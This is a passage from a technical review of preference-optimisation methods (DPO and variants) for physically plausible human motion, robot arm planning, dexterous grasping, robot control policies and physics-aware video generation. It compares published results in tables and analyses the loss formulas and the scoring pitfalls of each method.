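| 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.1476 | 2.29 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.4 | 0.1458 | 1.95 |
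| 5 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.1440 | 1.82 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.1 | 0.1421 | 1.17 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.1771 | 4.31 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.04 | 0.1848 | 4.41 |
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 0.2348 | 5.28 |

(The first row comes from the main comparison and may include more than one round. The others use one round.)

Both measures improve steadily until the ratio reaches 0.1 and then deteriorate sharply. At β = 20, halving λ from 2 to 1 made the result worse than training on winners without any preference loss, whereas raising λ to 5 made it only slightly worse. A team without the budget for a search should therefore start with a supervised term that is probably too strong.

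Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor result at β = 50 to overly aggressive preference updates. At the theoretical optimum, however, a larger β ties the model more closely to the reference. This closer tie could explain why the results at β = 50 lie between those of the untrained model and the best one. But it would not make the path error worse than the untrained model's, as happened with λ = 0.

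The ratio of β to λ explains both results. Setting λ to 1 at β = 20 had almost the same effect as setting β to 50 at λ = 2, and at β = 1 the model performed much like one trained on winners alone. The updates at β = 50 were probably too aggressive only relative to the supervised term. If so, β = 50 with λ = 5, a run nobody has published, should perform about as well as β = 20 with λ = 2.

SoPo's results fit this explanation. Its loss has no separate supervised term, and β multiplies the terms for both the winner and the loser, so changing β doesn't change the balance between them. When Tan and colleagues raised β from 0.25 to 1, the share of motions whose text ranked in the top three changed by only 0.1 percentage points.

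### More rounds

A second round of sampling and training lowered the path error from 0.1421 to 0.1324, and a third lowered it to 0.1298. Jerk fell from 72.1 to 63.6 and then to 62.3. Most of the further improvement came from the second round, so a team with a slow simulator could reasonably stop after two rounds.

Zhang and colleagues credit the fresh pairs. But extra rounds presumably also mean extra training steps, and the paper does not include a model trained equally long on the original pairs, so the contribution of the new simulations remains uncertain.

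### Results on a simulated human

In the text-only task, MotionStreamer already matched the text well. After simulation, 83.1 percent of its motions had their own text among the three best matches, compared with 89.5 percent for recorded motions put through the same simulation. PhysMoDPO raised this to 85.2 percent, closing about a third of the gap, while training on winners alone reached 83.6 percent. MaskedMimic, a policy that controls the simulated body directly from the text, reached only 63.1 percent. All of its motions are executable, but many do not show the requested action.

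The gains in the task with target positions look much larger, but they depend on the baseline. The original OmniControl was trained with one target joint at a time, while the test uses a varying number of joints, so Zhang and colleagues also retrained it with varying numbers. The table compares path errors after simulation for both versions and both robots.

| Body and baseline | Before preference training | Winners only | PhysMoDPO | Recorded motion |
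|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated human, one-joint training | 0.1998 | 0.1536 | 0.1298 | 0.0536 |
| Simulated human, multi-joint training | 0.0938 | 0.0972 | 0.0923 | 0.0536 |
| G1, one-joint training | 0.5954 | 0.4606 | 0.2918 | 0.1894 |
| G1, multi-joint training | 0.2372 | 0.2338 | 0.2240 | 0.1894 |
| H1 | 0.5121 | 0.3504 | 0.2497 | 0.2406 |

On the simulated human, PhysMoDPO reduced the path error by 35 percent with the one-joint baseline but by only 1.6 percent with the multi-joint one. Retraining the generator on the right kind of input, without any preference pairs, reduced the error by 53 percent. Much of the 35 percent improvement therefore comes from correcting a mismatch between training and test that ordinary training corrects better. A team should fix such mismatches before measuring what preference training adds.

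It mainly made the better baseline's motion smoother. Jerk fell from 64.1 to 58.0 and the Fréchet distance from 0.75 to 0.66, while text match was slightly worse. But recorded motions have a jerk of 63.0 after the same simulation, so the trained model already moves more smoothly than real people do. Reducing jerk below that level is not clearly an improvement, and it may be a mild form of the caution that the text score was supposed to prevent. Comparing joint speeds and ranges of movement with those of the recordings would help settle this.

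Zhang and colleagues also adapted the model to OMOMO, a dataset of people handling objects. They used its inputs to generate new pairs but did not train on its recorded motions. The path error fell from 0.3989 to 0.1900 with the one-joint baseline and from 0.1389 to 0.1339 with the multi-joint one. With the multi-joint baseline, training on winners alone gave a slightly lower path error (0.1319), but PhysMoDPO had the lower Fréchet distance (1.50 against 2.69). These results are encouraging for teams that have new kinds of requests but no matching motion capture.

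### Transfer to the G1 and H1 robots

The generator never trained on a robot's body. To test it on the Unitree G1, Zhang and colleagues converted each human motion to the robot's proportions and used a version of DeepMimic for the G1 to execute it in simulation. Gains in the text-only task were small. The correct text ranked in the top three for 76.4 percent of the motions, up from 75.6 percent before training, and jerk fell by 5 percent. Training on winners alone made both measures worse.

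With target positions and the multi-joint baseline, the path error on the G1 fell by 5.6 percent. This was a larger drop than on the simulated human, so the small gain there carried over to the G1.

The H1 test used a different robot and a controller based on a different system, HOVER. PhysMoDPO halved the path error and nearly matched the recorded motions. This is the best evidence that the generator learned more than how to suit the controller used to choose its training pairs. The paper doesn't state which OmniControl version was used on the H1, but the high starting error suggests it was the weaker one.

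Many motions still fail by a stricter measure than the average. *OmniControl* counts a motion as a failure if a controlled joint is ever more than 50 centimetres from its target. By this measure, 71 percent of motions on the H1 failed before preference training and 50 percent after it, compared with 27 percent of recorded motions.

For the real G1, Zhang and colleagues trained another controller because DeepMimic is hard to deploy on hardware. Twenty participants compared videos of the robot performing motions from PhysMoDPO with videos of motions from OmniControl or MaskedMimic, with 40 videos per method. Participants could answer that both were similar. They favoured PhysMoDPO for text match, smoothness and stability. The study did not include a model trained on winners alone, so it cannot separate the effect of DPO from that of the supervised term. The paper reports no success rate on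 the real robot.

On their project page, Zhang and colleagues show a failure on a request to jump, twist and land on both feet, and warn that highly dynamic motions may fail. The fixed controller could contribute to such failures. If DeepMimic cannot perform a twisting jump, every sample scores badly, and the winner may be the one that jumps least. That preference pair would reflect the controller's limits rather than the robot's.

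### Are the text scorer and the text metric related?

TMR provided the text score for choosing pairs. For the G1 evaluation, Zhang and colleagues trained a new TMR on motions converted to the robot's body and used it to measure text match and the Fréchet distance. The two models have different weights and process different bodies, but they share a design and a training protocol, so they may make the same mistakes. On the simulated human, the evaluation follows the protocols of MotionStreamer and OmniControl, and its independence from the score used to choose pairs depends on which encoders those protocols use.

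The results give little reason to suspect that the generator exploited TMR. In the test that added scores one by one, text distance fell from 4.23 to 3.43 when the pairs were chosen using only the tracking score. Adding the TMR score later lowered it only from 3.40 to 3.36. The better text match therefore came mostly from motions that no longer failed in simulation, since a person who falls over while walking doesn't look much like a person walking.

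A related metric can still miss the same errors as the scorer, so it helps to test the scorer directly. Tan and colleagues swapped "left" and "right" in the 783 of 2,192 test prompts that specified a direction and checked whether TMR scored the original text higher than the altered one. They concluded that TMR can detect such errors, while human annotators found that the generator often confused the two directions. The same check requires no training run and works for other details that matter to a robot, such as which hand moves or how many steps it takes.

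## Where preference pairs come from in robot grasping, planning and control

PhysMoDPO rated motions by running them under a tracking controller. For robot arms and hands, researchers have also built preference pairs from the distance between a planned path and the nearest obstacle, the outcome of a grasp, labels assigned by a script, and corrections made by a person at the robot. Like a motion clip, a planned path or a grasp is a finished output with one label. A policy that acts, observes the result and acts again is harder to train from preferences, because one label may cover hundreds of decisions.

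### Clearance from obstacles

In *NeurRAFT*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a motion planner for a seven-joint Franka arm. The planner receives a cloud of 3D points from depth cameras, the arm's starting position and the pose its hand should reach. It generates eight arm positions by flow matching and draws a smooth curve through them. It was first trained to imitate collision-free paths from classical planners. Because these examples contain no collisions, the loss doesn't train the planner to avoid a path that scrapes a shelf.

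To form pairs, Tian and colleagues sampled several paths for the same problem and measured the minimum clearance of each:

$$d_{\min} = \min_t\; \mathrm{sd}(R_t, E).$$

Here $R_t$ is the space the arm occupies at moment $t$, $E$ is the surroundings, and sd is the signed distance between them, which is negative if they overlap. The path with the largest $d_{\min}$ became the winner and the one with the smallest became the loser, unless the two values differed by less than 1 centimetre. When every sample fails, DSO's pass-or-fail label gives no pair, but $d_{\min}$ can still give one, with the shallowest collision as the winner. Computing $d_{\min}$ requires the exact geometry of the training scene, which the simulator supplies, but no simulation of forces.

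The loss is DPO with the flow-matching error in place of the likelihood, plus a supervised term on the original expert paths. PhysMoDPO applies its supervised term to the winners instead. The researchers trained two planners, each on paths from a different classical planner, with 24,125 and 6,583 preference pairs. Each planner received only about 1,500 to 1,650 updates, in batches of 16.

At run time, the planner generates several candidates and checks them against a surface reconstructed from the camera points. It discards those that appear to collide and picks the remaining one with the shortest hand path. Because the arm can usually reach the same hand pose with several joint arrangements, the candidates can also aim for different final arm positions. The table shows the first planner on the hardest of three test sets, which has 1,800 problems. "Imitation" is a model that continued training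 on the expert paths without the preference term.

| Candidates per problem | Success, imitation | Success, DPO | Collision-free candidates, imitation | Collision-free candidates, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% | 76.9% | 62.5% | 76.9% |
| 5 for one final position | 72.7% | 84.1% | 63.6% | 76.7% |
| 1 for each final position | 85.9% | 93.4% | 58.4% | 77.3% |
| 5 for each final position | 89.4% | 93.6% | 58.6% | 76.9% |

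DPO made individual paths much safer, but it raised the success rate by only 4 percentage points when there were many candidates to choose from. Generating and checking more candidates raised the imitation model's success by 27 points, more than DPO achieved with a single candidate. For a team that already filters its outputs, preference training should therefore mainly reduce the number of samples needed.

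The imitation model rules out longer training alone as the explanation for the gain. But Tian and colleagues did not train a model on only the high-clearance winners, so the contribution of the losing paths is unknown. In PhysMoDPO's tests, training on winners alone often produced much of the improvement.

In tests on more than 500 planning problems with a real Franka arm, DPO raised average success from 79.7 to 86.0 percent for the first planner and from 73.8 to 86.8 percent for the second. The largest gain was on shelves, where the second planner's success rose from 53 to 75 percent. Although the clearance labels came entirely from simulated scenes, the improvement carried over to noisy cameras and unfamiliar obstacles.

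### When a needless detour wins

Suppose an arm has to move its hand from one side of a tall box to the other, and the start and goal are both well clear of the box. The planner samples four paths:

| Path | Minimum clearance | Length of hand path |
|---|---|---|
| A, clips a corner of the box | −1.5 cm | 0.9 m |
| B, passes close to the box | 2 cm | 1.0 m |
| C, leaves a moderate gap | 5 cm | 1.2 m |
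| D, swings all the way round behind the arm | 12 cm | 2.8 m |

If clearance is the only score, D wins and A loses. Training then makes D's detour more likely, although C is safe and less than half as long. More rounds of sampling and training would strengthen this preference, because the longest detour would keep winning.

Path length is the obvious second score, but adding it under the dominance rule, which requires the winner to be better on every score, would leave no pairs here. Each safer path is also longer, and the path that collides is the shortest.

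A better rule treats clearance as a requirement and length as a cost. The team could cap the clearance score at 5 centimetres, if that is enough to cover errors in sensing and control, and use length to break ties:

$$s = \min(d_{\min},\; 5\ \text{cm}).$$

C and D now both score 5, and C ranks first because it is shorter. The training pair becomes C over A. The team could also add C over D, which would penalise the detour directly.

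Some features of NeurRAFT limit this problem. A path's minimum clearance can't exceed the clearance at its start or end, so if the arm has to finish 2 centimetres from a shelf wall, a detour can't raise the minimum above 2 centimetres. The supervised term also keeps the planner near the expert paths, and the final selection favours short paths, though only among those the model generates. Tian and colleagues don't report path lengths from before and after training, so their results don't show whether the paths became longer.

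### Whether a grasp holds

The natural label for a grasp is whether the object stays in the hand. In *EvolvingGrasp*, Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) used an object's shape to generate poses for a robotic hand with 24 joint angles. They tested each grasp in the Isaac Gym simulator along six directions (up, down, left, right, forward and back) and counted it as good if the object shifted by no more than 2 centimetres in every test. A person can also choose the good grasps, for example to keep the fingers off a camera lens.

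Their method, Handpose-wise Preference Optimization (HPO), compares a whole group of good grasps with a whole group of bad ones, and the groups can differ in size. With $h$ for a grasp's log-ratio between the model and the reference at one denoising step, the loss amounts to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{HPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\sum_{i\,\in\,\mathrm{good}} h_i - \sum_{j\,\in\,\mathrm{bad}} h_j\right]\right)\right].$$

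This avoids discarding grasps to make the groups the same size, but it introduces a bias when they are unequal. Suppose 4 of 16 grasps hold and 12 fail. If training lowers every log-ratio by 0.1, the bracket rises by (12 − 4) × 0.1 = 0.8. With β = 1, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.37, even though the model has only become worse at all the grasps. Dividing each sum by the number of grasps in it would remove this effect.

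HPO uses the denoising steps that the model actually took, as D3PO does. To limit the computation this requires, Zhu and colleagues first converted their diffusion model into a consistency model, which learns to map any noisy version of a sample directly to the finished one and needs only 2 to 8 steps to generate a grasp.

The method also has three physical constraints that do not depend on preferences. One draws the fingers to the object's surface, another pushes them out if they penetrate it, and the third keeps them from passing through each other. Zhu and colleagues add these constraints to the consistency model's training loss and also use their gradients to correct each grasp during generation. They tested the parts of the method separately on MultiDex, a dataset of everyday objects, with four denoising steps.

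| Version | Grasps that hold in all six directions |
|---|---|
| No constraints, no HPO | 60.0% |
| Constraints in training | 64.3% |
| Constraints in training, with HPO | 67.5% |
| Constraints during generation | 66.2% |
| Constraints in both | 75.3% |
| Constraints in both, with HPO | 76.8% |

The constraints contributed 15.3 percentage points and HPO another 1.5. Applying the constraints during generation slows sampling from 0.10 to 1.41 seconds per batch. Contact and penetration have useful gradients for a single pose, so direct correction works better here than it would for a test such as whether an object topples.

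Across four datasets and three denoising step counts, HPO improved 11 of 12 results, by 1.6 points on average. The largest gain was on MultiDex with eight steps, where success rose 4.7 points, from 75.6 to 80.3 percent. With other values of β, success in the same setting ranged from 76.8 to 79.4 percent, with no steady trend. Much of the 4.7-point gain may therefore come from chance or the choice of settings.

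Zhu and colleagues ran the preference training on the test split of each dataset, so the model learned from simulated grasps of the same objects used to evaluate it. The results show how well HPO adapts to known objects, which is useful in a factory with a fixed set of parts, but they are not evidence that it improves grasps of new objects. The researchers also show successful grasps with a real Shadow Hand after a failed first attempt, but they give no success rate.

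### One label for hundreds of actions

A robot control policy usually produces a short sequence of actions, called a chunk, then takes in new observations and produces the next. A small error puts the robot in a state slightly unlike the policy's training data, where another error is more likely. Even without that effect, if each of 30 chunks has a 2 percent chance of ruining the task, only 55 percent of runs succeed.

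Now suppose that a run fails because the gripper slips in chunk 25. If the whole run gets one label, the loss uses the sum of the log-ratios of all its actions:

$$h_\theta(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{N} h_\theta(s_t, a_t),$$

where $\tau$ is the trajectory, $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the action taken there. (The physics of the scene affects both models' probabilities equally, so it cancels.) The loss gives every term in this sum the same weight. Training therefore makes the 24 correct chunks before the slip less likely, along with the one that caused it.

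When a preference pair compares whole runs, training can penalise the correct early actions in a failed run along with the mistakes. With many pairs, this partly averages out because the same correct actions also appear in successful runs, but a team working on a real robot may have only a few dozen pairs per task. Deciding which actions deserve credit or blame for an outcome is called credit assignment. The two main remedies are to label shorter pieces of a run and to compare alternative actions at the same state.

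### Comparing segments

In *Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies*, Shan, Fan and colleagues (2024) compared 64-step segments cut from 250-step runs of a simulated robot arm. A segment in which the arm approaches a drawer correctly can therefore be preferred even if the arm later misses the handle, but all actions within a segment still share one label. A script assigned the labels, so the experiments do not test whether people can judge such short clips reliably.

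The loss leaves the reference model out of the comparison. With $e$ for the policy's denoising error and ρ in the role of β, Shan and colleagues derive

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(-\rho\,(e^w - e^l)\big)\big] + \mu\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{data}}[e].$$

(For training, they move the second term inside the sigmoid, which makes its weight μ easier to choose.)

The second term comes from a different choice of penalty. RLHF and DPO use the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence, which averages over the outputs of the model in training. The forward divergence averages over the reference model's outputs instead:

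$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta) = \text{constant} - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\log \pi_\theta].$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference. The reference has learned to imitate the dataset, so an average over its outputs is close to an average over the data. The denoising error replaces the log-probability. The forward penalty is therefore a supervised term on the whole dataset, including the losing segments.

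Shan and colleagues compared three losses by the change in success rate or, for the locomotion tasks, in average return.

| Task | Forward penalty | Diffusion-DPO | Preference term alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a door | +40% | +22% | −42% |
| Open a drawer | +47% | +7% | −74% |
| Press a button | +59% | +61% | −100% |
| Walker2d (two-legged walking) | +75% | −89% | −95% |
| Hopper (one-legged hopping) | +65% | −34% | −98% |
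| HalfCheetah (two-legged running) | +15% | −45% | −101% |

Diffusion-DPO made the policy worse on all three locomotion tasks. In the two tasks where Shan and colleagues tracked the denoising errors, the policy ranked more pairs correctly as training went on, but its errors on both preferred and rejected segments grew, which means it was losing the ability to produce either kind. The forward penalty largely prevented this.

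These results support adding a supervised term, but they do not show that the reference model should be removed, because the comparison does not include Diffusion-DPO with the same supervised term. Tian and colleagues used that combination for their arm planner.

Shan and colleagues also compared their method with Preference-IQL, which first fits a reward model to the comparisons and then trains a policy by reinforcement learning. Each method had the higher average score on three of six locomotion datasets. The two methods use different kinds of policy, and the DPO method used an extra network to filter its actions on these datasets, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss.

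*FDPP*, by Chen, Jha and colleagues (2025), likewise learns a reward from human preferences and then uses reinforcement learning to fine-tune a diffusion policy. It starts from the same kind of comparison as DPO but is not a DPO method. Its separate reward model can rate new runs without further human input and give different rewards to different steps. As in RLHF, however, the policy may learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

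### Weak automatic labels

*Preference Aligned Diffusion Planner for Quadrupedal Locomotion Control* (Yuan, Shang and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a controller for a four-legged robot on new runs in a simulator. Tian and colleagues describe its labels as weak preferences that need neither a true reward nor a human annotator. This makes it easy to label new runs throughout training, but some of the labels will be wrong.

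Random errors slow DPO down without necessarily misdirecting it. If a fraction $q$ of otherwise similar pairs have the wrong winner, the average push at the start of training shrinks by a factor of $1 - 2q$, so 20 percent wrong labels leave 60 percent of it. The loss then has a minimum at a finite value of the sigmoid's argument:

$$z^* = \log\frac{1-q}{q},$$

which is 1.4 for $q = 0.2$. Systematic errors are more harmful. If a weak rule always prefers the faster gait, including when the robot is about to stumble, more data will only teach the policy that mistake more thoroughly.

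### Human corrections on a real robot

A person watching a robot can often tell where a run started to go wrong. In *FlowPRO*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this ability to train vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into robot actions. They worked on a two-armed robot with π0, which Lyu and colleagues tuned by Flow Policy Optimization, and its successor, π0.5.

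When the operator sees an error, the robot moves back to where it was at a point the operator chooses, shortly before the error began. A headset displays the camera image from that point so that the operator can put the objects back in place. The operator then guides the robot through the correct movement. The failed segment becomes the losing trajectory and the correction becomes the winning one. Actions before the chosen point are not compared, so an error near the end of a run does not penalise the correct actions at the start.

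The two trajectories share only their first state, and after that they diverge. DPO needs two actions from the same state, so Wu and colleagues construct the missing one:

1. They take a state on the failed trajectory and use the next 50 steps, one second of movement, as the losing chunk.
2. They find the closest point on the corrected trajectory, judged by the gripper's position, orientation and opening.
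3. They draw a smooth curve that rejoins the corrected trajectory within the first 35 steps and then follows it for the remaining 15. This is the winning chunk.

States on the corrected trajectory have no failed action to compare against, so the same action chunk is used as both winner and loser. The preference term then cancels, leaving only the supervised and regularisation terms.

A synthetic curve could pass through an obstacle because no simulator checks it. Wu and colleagues reduce this risk by not starting any curve in the last 50 steps of a failed trajectory, where collisions usually happen. They saw no failures they could trace to these curves. The operator still has to judge how far back to go. Going back too far labels correct actions as losing, and going back too little can leave out the cause of the error.

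The loss adds a regularisation term to DPO. Write $r^w$ and $r^l$ for β/2 times the drop in flow-matching error, relative to the reference model, on the winning and losing chunks. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PRO}} = -\log\sigma(r^w - r^l) - \tfrac12\sum_{r\,\in\,\{r^w,\,r^l\}}\big[\log\sigma(r) + \log\sigma(-r)\big].$$

The first part is ordinary DPO. The second, the regularisation term, is smallest when $r$ is zero and grows in both directions, so it penalises any large change from the reference. Suppose one model has $r^w = 1$ and $r^l = -1$, and another has $r^w = -9$ and $r^l = -11$. The gap is 2 for both, so the DPO part is 0.13 for both, but the second model has become much worse at the correct action. The regularisation term is 1.6 for the first model and 10 for the second.

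This loss is smallest at about $r^w = 0.75$ and $r^l = -0.75$, so the preference term has a finite target even if the labels never disagree. The full method, RPRO, weights this loss by one third and adds a supervised term on the winning chunks with a weight of 1.

Wu and colleagues ran three rounds of correction and training on four tasks, collecting 90 to 161 corrections per task in total. The table gives success rates with π0.5, averaged over three training runs with 100 attempts each.

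| Method | Packing cosmetics | Capping a pen | Plugging in a USB lamp | Filling a pencil case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections merged into the demonstrations (DAgger) | 86% | 86% | 82% | 85% |
| Corrections as a fixed share of each batch | 93% | 92% | 89% | 87% |
| Good or bad label as an extra input | 92% | 94% | 93% | 88% |
| Preferences over whole trajectories | 95% | 93% | 91% | 90% |
| Preferences at each state (RPRO) | 99% | 99% | 95% | 93% |

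The method in the second row is the best test of whether the failed actions add anything, because like RPRO it gives the corrections a fixed share of each batch, but it trains only on the winners. RPRO beat it by 6 or 7 percentage points on every task. About half of RPRO's advantage over DAgger comes from giving the corrections more weight in each batch, which requires no preference loss.

Training on whole-trajectory preferences uses the same loss but adds up the rewards over each trajectory, and it scored 3 to 6 points lower with π0.5. This result is relevant to credit assignment because Wu and colleagues attribute it to a weaker signal at each state. However, whole trajectories needed so much memory that the researchers had to leave out some states, so part of the gap may come from training on less data.

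The parts of the loss were tested on the cosmetics task after one round with 40 corrections. The last column shows attempts in which the objects started in areas the original demonstrations never covered.

| Loss | Familiar positions | New positions |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised term only | 90% | 75% |
| DPO only | 13% | 5% |
| DPO and supervised term | 87% | 70% |
| DPO and regularisation | 88% | 81% |
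| All three (RPRO) | 94% | 91% |

Plain DPO nearly destroyed the policy. Its reward on the winning actions fell far below zero, so the model became much worse at the very movements that the operator had demonstrated. Adding the supervised term prevented the collapse, but the result was no better than with the supervised term alone. (With 100 attempts per condition, differences of 3 and 5 points could be chance.)

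A weak supervised term doesn't explain this. With the published weights, its gradient on the winner's error is initially more than three times the preference gradient. But it acts only on the winner, so the error on the loser can still grow. Both chunks start from the same state and often lie within a few centimetres of each other, so a model that becomes much worse at one probably also becomes less accurate at similar actions. PhysMoDPO did benefit from DPO with only a supervised term, but its pairs consisted of whole motions, which could differ much more. For pairs of short, nearly identical actions, the evidence from this one task favours limiting the change on both the winner and the loser.

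## Video generation, where a learned judge replaces the simulator

A simulator can rate a robot's motion because it has a model of the robot's body and surroundings. A generated video comes with no such model. To check a clip of a ball rolling off a table and bouncing, a simulator would need the ball's mass and elasticity, the scale of the scene, the force that set the ball rolling and the shape of surfaces the camera never shows. If the ball bounces high, the clip may contain a mistake, or the ball may be rubber. *PhyGDPO* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2025) concludes that real scenes are too complex to describe with such parameters. Zhao and colleagues could run their clips of robot arms in a simulator only because they knew the arm, and even then wrong depth estimates spoiled many runs.

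In place of a simulator, researchers use either a learned judge or real footage. The judge is usually a vision-language model that answers questions about a clip. Real footage obeys physics by definition, so it can serve as the winner in a preference pair. According to the survey *Video Generation Models* (2026), preference methods for video differ mainly in how they build reliable pairs. *PhyDetEx* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2025) and *PhysCorr* (Wang, Wang and Li, 2025) use a judge to choose both videos. PhyGDPO uses real footage as the winner, as does PhysHPO, the method in *Hierarchical Fine-grained Preference Optimization for Physically Plausible Video Generation* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025).

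| Method | Base model (parameters) | Training data | Result on a physics benchmark | Human study of the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhyDetEx | Wan2.1 (1.3 billion) | 2,500 generated pairs | VideoPhy, physical commonsense: 36.2 to 37.6 | None reported |
| PhysCorr | Wan2.1 (14 billion) | 108 generated pairs | VBench2, mechanics: 60.9 to 62.6 | None reported |
| PhyGDPO | Wan2.1 (14 billion) | 17,000 real videos, each with several generated losers | VideoPhy2: 12.9% to 16.3% | 104 people; 86.5% preferred it to the base model |
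| PhysHPO | CogVideoX (5 billion) | 21,085 real videos with several kinds of loser | VideoPhy: 39.6% to 45.9% | 15 volunteers, who rated it above the baselines |

### Judges that confuse "real" with "plausible"

Vision-language models make poor judges of physics without special training. PhyDetEx presents a test set of 500 clips, half with a physical fault. One model, MiniCPM-V 4.5, accepted 97.6 percent of the plausible clips but caught only 10.4 percent of the faulty ones.

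The verdicts also depend on whether the judge assumes a clip is real or AI-generated. On a separate benchmark of real and impossible videos, InternVL2.5 identified 65 percent of the impossible clips and accepted 78 percent of the real ones. When the prompt stated that the clips were AI-generated, it identified 90 percent of the impossible ones but accepted only 52 percent of the real ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that these models have some knowledge of physics but tend to equate "real" with "plausible" and "generated" with "implausible".

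PhyDetEx is a learned judge that decides whether a video clip is physically plausible and explains why. It is a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. To create training data, a language model rewrote the captions of 2,588 real clips so that one event in each became physically impossible, and a video generator produced a clip from each altered caption. PhyDetEx caught 75.6 percent of the implausible test clips, up from 57.2 percent, and accepted 89.2 percent of the plausible ones.

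Every plausible clip in this training set is real and every implausible one is generated, so the detector could have learned to recognise generated footage. The test results show that it did not rely mainly on this distinction. It accepted 223 of the 250 plausible test clips. Only 148 of the 250 are real, so it must have accepted at least 75 of the 102 generated ones. It still missed a quarter of the faulty clips, so its scores are noisy.

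To form preference pairs, the small Wan2.1 model generated 12 videos per prompt. The clip that the detector most confidently called plausible became the winner, and the one it most confidently called implausible became the loser. If all 12 got the same verdict, the clip with the least confident verdict took the missing role. The training loss combined DPO with a reconstruction term weighted twice as heavily. On VideoPhy, a benchmark of everyday physical interactions, the model's score for physical commonsense rose by 1.47 points and its score for matching the text rose by 1.15.

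As a control, the team repeated the training with pairs chosen by Qwen2.5-VL before its fine-tuning. Match to the text improved by 0.03 points and physical commonsense fell by 0.24. The team attributes the fall to the untuned judge being worse at assessing physics. But both changes are tiny and the paper doesn't report the spread over repeated runs, so it is safer to conclude that the untuned judge's choices had no measurable effect. The gain from the trained detector is also small, although both measures improved.

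### Why a consistency score can reward stillness

PhysCorr adds two scores. The first, subject consistency, is meant to catch objects that melt, change shape or vanish. An image-recognition network, DINOv2, turns frame number $i$ into a list of numbers $f_i$ that describes its contents. The score is the average similarity between neighbouring frames:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\cos(f_1, f_2) + \cos(f_2, f_3) + \dots + \cos(f_{N-1}, f_N)}{N-1},$$

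where $N$ is the number of frames. In a motionless clip all the frames are identical, so every cosine is 1 and the average is 1, the highest possible value. Any visible movement can only lower it.

The mechanics score is supposed to balance this. A language model writes an easier and a harder question about the mechanics of the requested scene, and a small video-language model answers them from the clip. The clip gets 0 if the first answer is wrong, 0.5 if only the first is right and 1 if both are. The final score averages the two parts, using a weight learned from human ratings of 3,000 videos.

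Whether the balance works depends on how the scores are scaled. Suppose the prompt asks for a ball dropping to the floor. Clip A is a frozen picture of the ball in mid-air, so its consistency is 1.00 and its mechanics score is 0. In clip B the ball falls and bounces correctly, with a consistency of 0.95 and a mechanics score of 1. With equal weights, B wins by 0.975 to 0.5. But PhysCorr first standardises consistency by subtracting the dataset's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If these are 0.96 and 0.02, A's consistency becomes +2.0 and B's becomes −0.5. A then wins by 1.0 to 0.25.

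*CoRe* (2026) documents another video generator that learned to produce nearly static clips, which score high on frame-to-frame consistency. PhysCorr's results show little sign of this. Dynamic degree, the measure of movement in the general video benchmark VBench, fell from 42.5 to 41.7 for one base model, VideoCrafter2, and rose from 94.4 to 94.8 for Wan2.1. It stayed at 42.5 when Wang and colleagues trained VideoCrafter2 on the consistency score alone. The formula is still flawed, but a short training run on 108 pairs did not make the clips noticeably more static.

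A judge that checks only for physical errors can also favour clips in which little happens, since they offer few chances for a mistake. The PhyDetEx detector accepted 66 percent of the clips from the small Wan2.1 model and 62 percent from the large one, which its developers attributed to the small model's simpler actions. With 50 prompts, however, the difference is only two clips. Such a judge can also pick a winner that ignores the prompt. *When Physical Preferences Meet Semantic Constraints* (2026) reports that this happens in more than half of pairs when physical comparison alone decides the winner.

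For its pairs, PhysCorr takes the highest- and lowest-scoring of four videos for each of 108 prompts. With 2,000 updates in batches of four, training uses each pair about 74 times, which invites overfitting. The loss also gives each pair a weight. Wang and colleagues describe it as favouring pairs with a large score gap, but their formula depends on how rare the two scores are:

$$w = \left(\frac{C}{\hat p(s^w)\,\hat p(s^l)}\right)^{a}.$$

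Here $\hat p(s)$ is the density of videos with a score near $s$, $C$ is a constant, and $a$ is 1 in the main runs. Suppose most videos score near 0.2 or 0.8. A pair with scores of 0.8 and 0.2 has a wide gap but gets a small weight because both scores are common. If scores around 0.5 are a fifth as common, a pair with scores of 0.50 and 0.48 gets 25 times as much weight, although the judge scores the two videos almost the same. Weighting by the gap itself, as in VideoDPO, a method for general video quality, would emphasise clear differences instead.

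The gains were modest. VideoCrafter2's VBench2 score for mechanics rose from 65.6 to 67.1, and its score for motion rationality rose from 17.2 to 22.4, which the paper reports as a 30 percent improvement. Wan2.1's overall VBench score rose from 74.00 to 74.19.

### Real videos as winners

If a generator cannot draw a convincing handspring, the best of its 12 attempts is still wrong. For PhyGDPO, Cai and colleagues avoided this limit by using real footage as the winners. They started with a million captioned videos, used a vision-language model to select the 135,000 richest in physical interactions, and then sampled 17,000 of those, favouring difficult actions. Wan2.1 then generated several videos for each caption to serve as the losers. The judges only decide which scenes to use and how much each loser counts, so their errors cannot turn a correct winner into a loser.

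The loss compares the real video with a whole group of $m$ losers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{group}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \sum_{j=1}^{m}\exp\Big(\beta\big[h_\theta(c,x^{l_j}) - h_\theta(c,x^w)\big]\Big)\right)\right].$$

With one loser, this is exactly the DPO loss. A larger group needs $2m+2$ network evaluations per update, because both the model and the reference must process every video. Cai and colleagues therefore train on an upper bound that uses one random loser at a time:

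$$\mathcal{L}_j = -\,m\,\gamma_j \log\sigma(\alpha_j z_j),$$

where $z_j$ is the usual DPO argument for the winner and loser $j$. A judge called VideoCon-Physics sets $\alpha_j$ and $\gamma_j$ so that worse losers count more. With the published settings, a loser with the lowest possible rating initially gets about 2.2 times the gradient of one with the highest.

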